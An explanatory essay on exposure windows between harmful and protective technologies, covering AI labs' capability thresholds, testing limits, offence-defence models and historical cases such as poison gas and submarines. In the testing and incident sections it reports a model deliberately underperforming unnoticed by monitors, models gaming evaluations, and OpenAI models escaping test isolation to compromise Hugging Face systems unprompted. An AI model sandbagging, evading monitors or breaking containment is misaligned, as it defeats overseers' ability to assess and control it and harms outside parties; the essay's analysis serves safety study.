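# Do Dangerous Capabilities Arrive Before Protective Ones?

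## What does it mean for harm to arrive before protection?

Some technologies could help a person, a group or a state cause mass death or comparable damage. Others could prevent such damage, detect it early, or help a society withstand it and recover. Both kinds often come from the same research. Work on viruses leads to vaccines and could lead to weapons, and a program that finds software flaws helps both the engineers who repair them and the intruders who exploit them. But the harmful and protective technologies develop on separate timetables, because different people invent, fund and deploy them.

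Whether harm or protection arrives first matters most where the damage would be hard to undo. The question has become pressing in artificial intelligence, where a new model may bring dangerous and protective capabilities at once. Answering it seems to require a date for the harm and a date for the protection, and people who choose different dates can reach opposite answers about the same events.

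### Three stages and the exposure window

A technology passes through three stages: it works somewhere, perhaps in a single laboratory; the relevant people have it; and enough of them use it to change how much harm occurs. For a harmful capability, the relevant people are those likely to misuse it, who may be soldiers, criminals or terrorists depending on the harm. For a protective one, they are the hospitals, software maintainers and public agencies that would have to act. Protection reaches the third stage only when it covers enough people or systems to reduce harm, so a vaccine that has passed its trials but sits in a warehouse has reached the second stage at best.

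On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the company's highest danger level for computer attack. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September and confirmed that day in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it had reached that level. A limited set of organisations got the model first, with paying customers and developers to follow within days, according to Axios in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI had said it would keep the strongest cybersecurity functions for a small group of trusted testers.

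So at least 27 days passed between the first sign of the capability and the start of the release. But a likely misuser didn't gain the capability on either date. A criminal with a paid account gets a model that refuses many requests, and software monitors how it responds to the rest. To have the capability in any useful sense, the criminal must get around those safeguards, steal the model, or wait for somebody to publish an equally capable one without them.

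The comparison that bears on safety therefore runs between the middle of one sequence and the end of the other. The exposure window is the time between likely misusers gaining access to a harmful capability and adequate protection being in place:

*exposure window = date of adequate protection − date of access by likely misusers*

The time society spends exposed to a harm can differ greatly from the gap between inventions. In a hypothetical case, a laboratory demonstrates a harmful capability in month 0, and the capability is widely accessible by month 12. A protection against it first works in month 3 and reaches sufficient coverage in month 30. The protection is invented only 3 months after the harm, but society spends 18 months, from month 12 to month 30, with the harm widely accessible and the protection incomplete.

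The 18 months are the result of a short sum:

*18 = 3 + 27 − 12*

The 3 is the gap between the two demonstrations. It is the smallest of the three numbers and the only one that a race between inventors would decide. The 27 is the deployment lag, the time from when the protection first worked to when it covered most of those who needed it. The 12 is the time the capability stayed out of misusers' hands, which is closely related to what the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the adaptation buffer.

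Suppose the inventors had got the protection working a year earlier, nine months before anyone demonstrated the harm. With the same deployment lag, coverage would arrive in month 18, and people would still be exposed for a window of six months even though the protection came first. Installing the protection a year faster, or keeping the capability from spreading for another year, would also have shortened the window by a year. If the subtraction gives zero or a negative number, protection was ready in time.

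In real cases, all of these dates are blurry. Each group of misusers has a separate window, since a capability that a well-funded state has this year may reach a criminal gang in three years and a lone individual later still. "Adequate" protection also has to be defined by a coverage threshold, which depends on the threat. A vaccination campaign can stop an outbreak without reaching everybody, while one unrepaired server may be enough to let an intruder into a hospital's network. Harmful capabilities also keep improving, so a protection that reaches full coverage in month 30 may guard only against what was dangerous in month 12. Finally, the length of a window doesn't determine the damage, since a week with a serious attack is worse than eighteen months in which nobody tries anything.

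OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* uses a similar phrase, "defender's window", for a period before the exposure window. It is a brief period when advances in AI give cyber defenders an advantage that may be temporary, and OpenAI wants governments to use it to get weaknesses fixed before attackers have the same tools. The exposure window opens only if defenders lose their lead before finishing these repairs, and if they have only started by then, most of the work will remain.

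### How AI companies define the harm threshold

We can't say when the window starts without deciding when a capability becomes dangerous. A harm threshold is the level of capability at which a stated kind of severe harm becomes substantially easier to cause. The companies that build frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) publish documents that set these thresholds for their own products. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated such a document, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Most of these commitments remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of the practices into law.

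OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company tracks a capability closely only if it meets five tests. There must be a plausible path from the capability to the harm, and evaluators must be able to measure progress along it. The harm must be severe, and it must be something people could not cause with the tools of about 2021. It must also be immediate or have no feasible remedy.

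OpenAI then sets two thresholds. A "High" model significantly increases an existing danger, and a "Critical" model creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. In biology and chemistry, a High model gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help towards making a known threat. A Critical model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process through connected equipment with no human involved. In computer security, a High model can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws across many well-protected critical systems on its own, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a one-line goal. Astra reached the Critical level in computer security. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a High model and while still developing a Critical one.

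In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union, while keeping the older one as the foundation of its approach. The new document sets a far lower bar for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Yet its upper tiers for biology and computer attack nearly repeat the wording of the older document's High and Critical thresholds. Using nearly the same capability thresholds for two very different definitions of harm suggests that the company based them on judgements about what kind of help is dangerous, rather than on a number of deaths.

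Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, makes a similar division in biology and chemistry. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, sets a lower threshold for models that significantly help people with something like an undergraduate science degree to make and use known types of weapons with catastrophic potential. The higher threshold covers new weapons with consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches it if it can substitute for the scarce specialists, perhaps hundreds in the world, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Other thresholds cover possible sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research.

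Google DeepMind (2025), Google's AI laboratory, calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and reserves them for the threats that call for its strictest governance. In April 2026 it added another kind of threshold, Tracked Capability Levels, in certain domains. The companies' approaches to persuasion are much less settled. OpenAI left persuasion out of the *Preparedness Framework* because it did not fit the definition of severe harm, and the later document describes its approach to "harmful manipulation" as exploratory.

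When a model crosses one of these lines, the company must train it to refuse harmful requests, monitor how people use it, vet those who get fuller access, and guard its parameters against theft. These measures delay the start of the exposure window, but they bring its end closer only by giving others time to work on protection.

How far the start moves also depends on competitors. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that early versions of Anthropic's policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it would do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if a careful developer stops and others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace. OpenAI likewise reserves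 the right to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without them, provided it says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully add to the overall risk.

A company can still delay access to its own models by choosing not to release them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as reported by Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But the capability itself becomes accessible as soon as any developer releases a model that has it, or someone steals or replicates one.

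### What the tests can show

Three kinds of test help place a model relative to a threshold. Those that come closer to the harm itself take longer and cost more.

A knowledge test consists of questions with known answers, such as how to troubleshoot a laboratory procedure. Software can grade it in minutes and repeat it for every version of a model. In a task test, the model has to do something, such as operate tools, write working code, or break into a practice network built by the evaluators. Success shows that the model can turn its knowledge into a sequence of actions, at least in the test's simplified setting. Neither test involves the person who would have to use the model.

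A human uplift trial measures how much an AI system improves people's performance on a task. Researchers randomly assign people to a group that may use the AI system or a group that has only the tools people had before it, give both groups the same safe stand-in for a dangerous task, and compare the results. If 30 per cent of the first group succeed and 20 per cent of the second, the uplift is 10 percentage points. A model can score very well on a knowledge test and produce no uplift, because a search engine would have done as well or because the hard part is manual skill rather than information. But these trials take months, by which time newer models are often available, and the volunteers may be less persistent than someone with a real motive.

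OpenAI organises its testing around much the same trade-off. It uses automated tests to measure proxies for a dangerous capability, and decides in advance what score would indicate that a model may have crossed the threshold. It then checks whether the proxies were right through slower "deep dives", which can include laboratory studies, outside assessments and attacks on the model by human experts.

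OpenAI notes that low scores on some of the quick tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but high scores do not establish that it has. Similarly, passing an anatomy exam is necessary but not sufficient for becoming a surgeon.

A low score is weaker evidence than it once was that a model lacks a dangerous capability, and it needs more checking. Testers may not have drawn out the model's full ability, so OpenAI treats any one-time measurement as a lower bound on what users may later get from it. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often tell tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform without its monitors noticing, although this was in adversarial trials where testers pushed it to evade detection, so the result does not show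 that Astra hid anything of its own accord.

Bengio and colleagues record that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. The 7 August announcement about Astra was of the same kind. Treating such an announcement as the date a danger became real may therefore place the danger too early, while poor testing leads to dates that are too late. The dates for harmful capabilities are uncertain by an amount that is hard to estimate, even though the tiers and dated notices make them look precise.

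### Capability, intent and realised harm

All of these tests concern capability, meaning what somebody could do with the system, not intent or realised harm. A catastrophe from misuse requires a person who wants to cause it, has the capability and the other means, and is not stopped by any protection. Few people want to cause mass death, which is one reason a capability can exist for years without a disaster. Such a period is therefore weak evidence that protection is adequate, because it may be that nobody has tried.

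It is also unsafe to wait for realised harm as proof that the threshold was real. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave society vulnerable. The dilemma is sharper for rare and extreme harms than for common ones. Cyberattacks happen daily and leave a record, and evidence that attackers use AI in them has been growing. For an engineered pandemic, conclusive data would come only after the pandemic had begun.

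One 2026 incident fits this scheme badly. During internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI, no one had instructed them to target it. The damage therefore occurred before any release and without a malicious user. The exposure window defined above starts when likely misusers gain access, but for this kind of harm it would have to start at the first stage, when the system works somewhere. OpenAI afterwards paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also committed to revising its *Preparedness Framework* so that safeguards cover training as well as deployment.

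### Is there a threshold for society's protection?

The other end of the window, when protection arrives, has had far less attention. A protection threshold would state the level and coverage of protection needed to keep a given harm below a given level. For example, it might require that a vaccine can reach a certain number of people within a certain number of days, or that a certain share of hospitals can keep working through a network attack. The companies' frameworks set no such threshold. At the Critical level for biology, OpenAI promises to "contribute towards" better public policy and pandemic preparedness, and at the High level for computer security, towards better policies and tools for defence. Anthropic plans, for new biological and chemical weapons, to identify the most worrying pathways and give policymakers recommendations on early detection and response. Both companies promise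 effort, but neither says what defences society must have in place before it releases a model.

The omission is odd, because the harm thresholds already depend on assumptions about those defences. One of OpenAI's five tests is whether feasible remedies exist, and OpenAI justifies the Critical biological threshold partly by saying that few societal safeguards would be available. Better safeguards would make the same model less dangerous, but the framework doesn't measure whether they have improved. Likewise, the seven points OpenAI listed as most important for the safety of the Astra release all concern the model or the company's own systems, not how well prepared the owners of the world's software were.

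In fairness, the companies control their models but not hospitals or power grids. A release rule that depended on national preparedness would also need somebody to measure that preparedness. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) is one attempt to do so. It notes that tests of a model have limited power to predict risk, because risk also depends on where and how people use the model. It borrows its method from the study of natural disasters and other shocks, defining what makes a society resilient and then finding measurable proxies for each part of the definition.

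The framework has three components. Vulnerability covers the background conditions that make a society more susceptible to harm. Coping capacity is what the society can draw on to respond and recover immediately after a shock. Adaptive capacity covers the policies and other measures that lower the likelihood or severity of harm over the medium and long term. The paper gives sample indicators for two kinds of risk.

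| Component | Cyber risks | Chemical and biological risks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Reliance on digital services; number and severity of attacks | Population health and density; baseline healthcare capacity; presence of extremist groups |
| Coping capacity | Incident tracking and response; supply of security professionals; rate at which users install software fixes | Emergency response plans; trained responders; stockpiles of medical countermeasures |
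| Adaptive capacity | Training of future specialists; secure design of software; protection of critical infrastructure | Long-term preparedness planning; screening of orders for synthetic genetic material; equipment standards |

Including the presence of extremist groups lets the assessment account for intent, which testing a model cannot do. Other indicators, such as the rate at which users install fixes and the size of a stockpile, come close to measuring coverage in the sense the exposure window requires. Some are much looser, such as the number of users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The authors suggest it as a proxy for the supply of cybersecurity professionals, though most programmers do not work in security. They call their selection indicative only, and acknowledge that better indicators will require evidence about how AI causes harm in practice.

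A completed table of this kind could change decisions about a model. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that developers might give lower priority to a model's modest offensive abilities in countries that are resilient to cyberattack, and set stricter refusal rules in countries that are not. This is difficult to apply to models sold worldwide, because an attacker in a well-defended country can choose a target in a poorly defended one.

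The paper applied the framework to Australia using public data. For biological risks, it used an international health security index with detailed published scores. It found no usefully detailed index for cybersecurity, and much of the other information was hard to get in up-to-date form. The exercise still identified specific gaps. The paper concluded that Australia might benefit from better stockpiles and supply chains for health emergencies, screening of chemical and biological purchases, and closer adherence to good security practice across government.

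They did not give Australia an overall score. The main obstacle they report is that, without a defined level of sufficient resilience or comparable scores for other countries, they could not tell whether Australia's results were adequate. More data of the same kind would not remove this obstacle. Many of their sources were rankings, which can show whether Australia is ahead of its neighbours but not whether any country on the list has enough protection.

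## Why might attack or defence gain first from a new technology?

A society needs more protection when it is easier to attack, and a new technology can make both attack and defence easier. Scholars of international security call the relative difficulty of attack and defence the offense-defense balance. The political scientist Robert Jervis developed the idea in 1978 to help explain why states go to war. When attacking is easier than defending, each state has more reason to fear its neighbours and to strike first. Later writers have applied the idea to computer networks, pathogens and AI.

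### A ratio that is hard to measure

In 1998 Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann defined the offence-defence balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome a defence that cost $1 million, the balance is 3:1 and favours defence.

This ratio is hard to quantify outside ground warfare. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that published cost estimates for offensive cyber operations differ by six orders of magnitude. The answer also depends on which outcomes are counted. Cyberattacks have cost a great deal of money, but their military effects have been more limited, so the same record can suggest that offence is strong or weak.

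Slayton argues in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* that a measure of whether attack or defence has the advantage must include what an operation is worth to each side, as well as what it costs. Slayton's example is Stuxnet, the American and Israeli sabotage of Iran's nuclear enrichment plant. In the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), Slayton estimates that it probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran and delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months. On cost alone, the defence had the advantage, but both sides valued the programme at far more than they spent, so a determined attacker might be willing to pay for such an operation again.

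### Why growth on both sides can help attackers first

A fixed ratio such as 3:1 implies that scale makes no difference, so if $3 million overcomes $1 million, $6 million overcomes $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) dropped this assumption in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* and examined what happens as both sides invest more.

They start from a contest success function, a rule that takes the attacker's investment *A* and the defender's investment *D* and gives the success *S* that the attacker can expect:

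*E[S] = F(A, D)*

Investment can mean money, troops or hours of searching, and success can be a matter of degree. The function relating both sides' investments to the attacker's success gives two measures of the balance. The first is the defender's investment divided by the smallest investment that would give the attacker a chosen level of success. This is the inverse of Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio, so a larger number favours attack. The second is how the attacker's success changes as both investments grow in a fixed ratio.

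In their model of an invasion, equal growth in both sides' forces helps the attacker at first and the defender later. A border has ten crossings. An attacker must outnumber the defender by two to one at a crossing to break through, and no more than one unit of force fits at any crossing. The defender can't tell where the attack will come, so it spreads its force evenly, while the attacker concentrates. When each side has one unit, the attacker sends all of it to a crossing held by a tenth of a unit, and 0.8 units get through. With three units each, 1.2 get through. With four, the figure falls back to 0.8, and with five it is zero, because the defender now has half a unit at every crossing and the attacker cannot bring more than one to any.

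Garfinkel and Dafoe call the early part of this process "gap exploitation", when extra resources help the attacker overwhelm places that the defender covers thinly. They call the later part "defensive saturation", when the defender has covered so much ground that few gaps remain. Both effects occur without either side becoming cleverer or changing its share of total resources.

The pattern occurs if four conditions all hold. First, fully defending any point reduces the attacker's success there to almost nothing. Second, a defender with enough resources can fully defend every point. Third, at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to find a point where it clearly outmatches the defender. Fourth, the attacker gains something significant by succeeding anywhere, and almost nothing by failing everywhere.

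Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor works nine times in ten. On average, one missile gets through out of ten, and ten get through out of a hundred. Equal growth in missiles and interceptors therefore keeps helping the attacker, unless the defender can fill the air with enough interceptors to stop every missile. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt this is possible because the interceptors would get in each other's way. The later turn towards defence therefore depends on whether a defender can cover everything that matters.

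### A system with ten flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to undiscovered software flaws. AI can help both attackers and defenders find more of these flaws without spending more.

A system has ten flaws. Attacker and defender each find any given flaw with probability *p*, independently of each other, and the defender fixes everything it finds before the attacker can use it. The attacker holds a usable flaw if it found one that the defender missed, which for any single flaw has probability *p(1 − p)*. The chance that it holds at least one of the ten is:

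*1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^10*

The table gives this chance, and then the same chance for a defender who fixes only some of the flaws it finds.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Defender fixes all it finds | Defender fixes 90% | Defender fixes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61% | 61% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 96% | 99% |
| 0.95 | 39% | 77% | 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 9.5% | 68% | 99.9% |

If the defender fixes every flaw it finds, better searching helps the attacker at first and the defender later. More generally, if each side has a chance *p* of finding any given flaw and the defender fixes a fraction *f* of those it finds, the attacker's chance of finding a given flaw unfixed is *p(1 − fp)*. This chance rises until *p* reaches *1/(2f)*. At *f* = 0.5 that point is *p* = 1, so every advance in searching helps the attacker. A technology that helps find flaws but not fix them may therefore make the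 system less safe, however good it becomes.

If *p* rises over the years as AI models improve, the exposure window would open while searching was still mediocre and close only when searching was nearly perfect and repairs had kept up. There can therefore be a long dangerous period in the middle even when attackers and defenders are equally matched.

The example assumes that the two sides search independently. If they use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this overlap favours the defender, who can fix the flaws the attacker would have found. This could offset some of the attacker's early gain from automation.

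The assumption that the flaws run out is more doubtful. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, used data on how quickly discoveries slow down as the same software is searched repeatedly. Discoveries by a simple automated method slowed so sharply that it soon found almost nothing new. Discoveries by groups of people paid to report flaws slowed much more gently, and their model predicts new ones even ten years later. If AI searches as inventively as people do, defenders may face a steady supply of flaws, and *p* will stay well below 1. Lohn and Jackson accept that the supply must be finite, but see no sign that human searchers are near the limit. Their model also suggests that deploying repairs faster could matter more than automating the writing of either repairs or attacks.

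The ten-flaw example also leaves out time. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models a system in which flaws keep appearing, defenders gradually discover them, and each discovered flaw joins a queue for repair. Attackers working on a flaw attract more attackers. The average number of successful attacks per flaw stays finite only if the number of attackers grows more slowly than both the rate of discovery and the spare repair capacity (the rate at which defenders can fix flaws minus the rate at which new ones arrive).

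In their numerical example, the attackers' growth rate starts at 0.15, below both the discovery rate of 0.25 and the spare repair capacity of 0.20. Each flaw suffers 34 successful attacks on average. Then AI doubles the capabilities of both sides. Discovery rises to 0.50 and spare repair capacity to 1.20, but the attackers' growth rate rises to 0.55, which is below the repair figure but above the discovery rate. Most flaws still suffer a limited number of attacks, but a few stay hidden for so long, and attract so many attackers, that the average has no upper limit.

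This result depends on doubling only some of the model's rates. Attackers recruit one another twice as fast but leave at the old rate, so their net growth nearly quadruples. If every rate doubled, including the arrival of new flaws and the departure of attackers, events would happen twice as fast and the average would still be 34. In another version of the model, attackers gradually lose interest in a flaw, and the average stays finite. The lesson about bottlenecks is more reliable than the figures. Money spent on repair does little for a defender limited by discovery, and vice versa. With a fixed budget, the defender in the model does best when the discovery rate equals the spare repair capacity.

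Attackers, defenders and potential victims also adapt to one another. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), the defender first commits to a level of testing and repair, and the attacker observes this before deciding how hard to search, so strong defences can reduce the number of attempts as well as their success. Potential victims adapt too. Tabarrok, in *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance*, compares a new method of attack to a rise in the price of oil, which costs users less than it first appears because many of them switch to something else. The first effect of a new weapon may likewise be larger than its lasting effect. This is less reassuring for a catastrophe, because the first effect may do irreversible damage.

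### General advantages, and where they fail

These models treat attackers and defenders largely alike, except that the defender can close a gap. Real attackers and defenders differ in many ways, and so do the AI systems they use. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) lists six factors that affect whether an AI system mainly threatens or protects society: its raw capabilities, who can use it, how easily people can adapt it, how it spreads, what safeguards it has, and the political and social setting.

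Most of these factors can favour either attack or defence. In the worked example on disinformation, a model with deep medical knowledge can write more convincing falsehoods about health and can also detect subtler ones. If the model is adaptable, propagandists can remove its safeguards and defenders can quickly update their detectors. Restricting access hinders both groups. Safeguards are the clearest exception, since they aim to block harmful uses while leaving protective ones available. An analyst can use the list to decide what to examine, but not to predict which side will gain first.

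Corsi and colleagues nevertheless expect attack to be easier in many cases, because exploiting a weakness takes less coordination than defending everything. Attackers choose the target and the moment, and they need to succeed only once. But the first update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) points out that an attack commonly takes several steps, each of which gives the defender a chance to notice. An attack with five steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of passing unnoticed, would go entirely unnoticed only 59 per cent of the time. Being able to choose the target also helps most when the attacker will accept any victim, as a criminal seeking a ransom might. The planners of Stuxnet, by contrast, had to reach one particular plant, and needed knowledge of its machinery that its engineers had mostly never stored on a computer.

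Attackers can also tolerate failure. A tool that works one time in twenty may be useful to an intruder who can run it again, while a hospital can't accept a repair that shuts down its systems. This advantage lasts only while failures do the attacker little harm and go unnoticed. Lohn and Jackson modelled fraudulent emails sent to an organisation, where every extra message raises both the chance that somebody falls for one and the chance that somebody reports one. With their assumed values for human writers, the chance of getting in undetected peaked at 28 per cent and then fell as the campaign grew. An AI that wrote as persuasively as a skilled human fraudster raised the peak to 84 per cent. Adding software that caught a quarter of the messages brought it back to 28 per cent.

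*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) provides some experimental evidence on the defender's burden of staying reliable. AI agents attacked and defended live systems in hacking contests. When a defence counted as successful only if it kept the services running, the defenders' success rate did not differ significantly from the attackers' rate of gaining entry. This doesn't prove that the rates are equal, and the contests lacked constraints that defenders face in places like hospitals, such as old equipment and cautious managers. But the result suggests that the attackers' usual advantage comes more from the conditions in which defenders work than from the task itself.

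Intruders also have an advantage because they can often check easily whether an attempt worked, while defenders can't easily confirm that no flaw remains. Quick, clear feedback also makes a task well suited to AI. But defenders get the same feedback by attacking their own systems, which Slayton considers one of the best ways to protect them. Checking also becomes expensive for attackers when their goal is a physical effect at a distant site.

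Attackers' most direct advantage in timing is that they don't need everyone to adopt a new technology. One competent group with a new tool can do damage, while protection may have to reach thousands of organisations. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes "trailing-edge" organisations, which are poorly funded, run old systems and cannot adopt AI defences themselves, yet face attackers strengthened by AI. Defenders' disadvantage shrinks where one organisation can protect many others, as when a software company installs a security fix on all its customers' machines.

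Defenders also have advantages, starting with earlier access. A developer can give a new model to trusted defenders first, as OpenAI did with Astra's strongest security functions. This head start helps only if it lasts longer than defenders take to install repairs. Suppose the defender in the ten-flaw example finds each flaw with probability 0.9, and fixes all those it finds, while the attacker's probability is still 0.1. The attacker's chance of holding a usable flaw then falls from 61 per cent to just under 10. But if the attacker reaches 0.9 before the defender has installed any repairs, the attacker is almost certain to hold one.

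Defenders also outnumber attackers and usually have more money in total, but this helps only to the extent that they share the benefits. A bank's security team does nothing for a small clinic unless the bank passes on its findings or both buy software from a company that acts on them. Attackers can look for poorly defended targets such as the clinic.

Defenders' greatest strength may be their control over the systems they protect. They decide how to build their networks, can observe what happens inside them, and have complete access where an outsider has only a partial view. They often waste this advantage, and Slayton attributes most failures of cyber defence to poor management. The advantage is also much weaker outside computing. Nobody can redesign the human body in response to a new pathogen as an engineer would redesign a network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study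 which finds that biology currently favours offence.

Finally, defenders can work legally, so they can hire openly, buy equipment, share data and ask the police for help, while most attackers must hide. The law offers less protection against a government that regards its own operations as legitimate, or against criminals whose government shelters them. Since states have the largest teams and some of the most advanced tools, the law restrains the most capable attackers least.

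### Can a whole domain have one balance?

These exceptions support a more basic objection, that questions such as "does AI favour attack in cyberspace?" have no answer. Slayton argues that a balance between attack and defence exists only for a specific operation with a specific goal, between adversaries with particular abilities. Stealing files from a careless company and sabotaging a guarded factory are both cyberattacks, but knowing what makes the first easy is little help in judging the second. Lohn collected nine general arguments for an offensive advantage and nine for a defensive one, then considered how AI might change each of them. He found that it would strengthen some, weaken others and leave some unchanged, with no single answer overall.

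The problem remains even for a single pair of countries, because either might attack the other and each direction has its own balance between attack and defence. An essay from The Course Correct adds that protection against one enemy can increase the danger from another. In its invented example, a country builds impenetrable walls against an invasion by one neighbour. A second neighbour has secretly stockpiled biological weapons but has never used them, because it fears that the disease would spread back to its own people. The walls remove that fear, so a plainly defensive technology makes the worst attack more likely.

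The best reply accepts most of this and narrows the question. Garfinkel and Dafoe define an offense-defense balance for a given objective, form of conflict and set of actors. Lohn adds that the current balance matters less than how it is changing. Someone deciding whether to fund a tool that installs repairs automatically needs to know only whether it would help criminals or hospitals more, not which of them is ahead today. Models like the ten-flaw example can show which side would gain more if their assumptions fit the case. The same approach can be applied even to the walls, provided the analysis includes the second neighbour.

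The reply doesn't explain how to combine the separate balances. The essay tries a geometric mean, which combines a balance of 3:1 in favour of defence in one conflict and 1:50 against it in another into about 1:4, and notes that other methods would give different results. Any average is a poor guide to catastrophic harm. A country that can defeat nine of its ten likely attackers is still exposed to the tenth, and if that attacker could kill millions of people, the other nine balances hardly affect the danger.

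## How long did protection lag behind earlier dangerous technologies?

For one weapon and one group of defenders, it is often possible to date both the threat and the protection against it, though no single number describes a country's balance against all its possible enemies. The table gives these dates for six threats. The first three rows cover Britain, which encountered air raids, submarine attacks on its merchant ships and poison gas within four months of each other in 1915.

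| Threat | First use or demonstration | First usable protection | Wide protection | What stayed unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison gas | April 1915 | May 1915: a mask good for about five minutes | May 1915 for that mask; by spring 1917 for a reliable one | Skin; civilians near the front |
| Submarines | February 1915 | April 1917: convoys | November 1917: 88% of British sailings | Ships joining, leaving or falling behind a convoy |
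| Air raids | January 1915 | February 1935: radar demonstrated | September 1939: a chain of coastal stations | Cities at night, until 1941 |
| Long-range nuclear missiles | August 1957: first Soviet test flight | July 1962: first test interception | Never | Almost everything, against a large attack |
| Internet worms | November 1988 | November 1988: fixes for the first major worm | From October 2003: monthly fixes for Windows | Machines whose owners don't install the fixes |
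| Smallpox as a weapon | Soviet programme after 1945 | 1796: vaccination | By the 1970s | Most people born since routine vaccination ended |

Six cases are too few to establish a typical lag. They are also a skewed sample, because they are famous and well documented, and most of the documents come from countries that survived the threat.

### Gas and masks

On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, the German army made the first successful gas attack of the First World War, against troops who had no protection from gas. *Chemical Warfare and Medical Response During World War I* (Fitzgerald, 2008) puts the dead at more than 1,000. *Gassed!* (Speaker, 2017) gives a total of about 5,000 deaths for that attack and a second one two days later. The French had disregarded intelligence reports of the preparations.

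Masks arrived very quickly, but the first ones barely worked. According to Scientific American's *Defense against Poison Gas, 1915*, volunteers made over a million cloth pads, which reached British troops towards the end of April. The pads gave no protection when dry and let no air through when soaked. The Australian War Memorial's *Black Veil respirator* describes a better mask, which virtually every British soldier had by 20 May. It protected the wearer for about five minutes in a normal concentration of gas.

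The army reached full coverage in four weeks, but with a mask that might not last through an attack. A hooded helmet followed. According to one Australian War Memorial page, all British soldiers on the Western Front had the helmet by 6 June, but the memorial's page on the earlier mask says most troops had it by early July. The first really good British mask, the small box respirator, came in 1916. The Australian War Memorial's *Small Box Respirator* calls it the most effective of the war, and Fitzgerald notes that its makers could modify it for new gases.

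British troops at Ypres already had a helmet designed for phosgene when Germany first used the gas in December 1915, according to the 1914-1918-online encyclopedia entry *Gas Warfare*. Speaker recounts that by the spring of 1917, masks had brought the contest between gas and protection to a stalemate, and gas mainly hurt soldiers who were slow to put their masks on.

In July 1917 Germany began using mustard gas, which burns the skin and so could injure soldiers wearing masks. Masks still protected the eyes and lungs, but in the first weeks more than 14,000 gas casualties reached British medical stations, and about 500 of them died. Over the whole war, gas caused about 1.3 million casualties and 91,000 deaths. Those figures are rough, and the official count of about 5,200 civilian casualties is almost certainly too low. Villagers near the front breathed the same gas as the soldiers, often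 without masks or training.

Britain gave its civilians protection against gas before the Second World War began. By September 1939 the government had issued 38 million masks, enough for nearly everybody, according to the National Archives' *War Gas*. Nobody dropped gas on British cities, so we don't know how well the masks would have worked. They may have helped deter an attack, but Germany also had reason to fear that Britain would retaliate with gas.

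### Submarines, convoys and sonar

In February 1915 Germany declared the waters around Britain a war zone, and its submarines were soon sinking about two merchant ships a day. Convoys, groups of merchant ships sailing with warships to guard them, eventually provided effective protection. Navies had used convoys since the fourteenth century. *Anti-Submarine Measures from World War I* (Naval Historical Review, 2005) recounts that the British naval staff still advised against them in January 1917, because tacticians doubted that a method from the age of sail could work for steamships.

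The Admiralty changed its mind about convoys in late April 1917, the worst month of the war for shipping. Submarines sank about 868,000 tons that month and 509,000 in August, a fall of 41 per cent, according to British figures in 1914-1918-online's *Atlantic U-boat Campaign* (2016). Convoys were one of several causes. The United States had also entered the war and sent escort ships, and the Allies were using better weapons and more aircraft.

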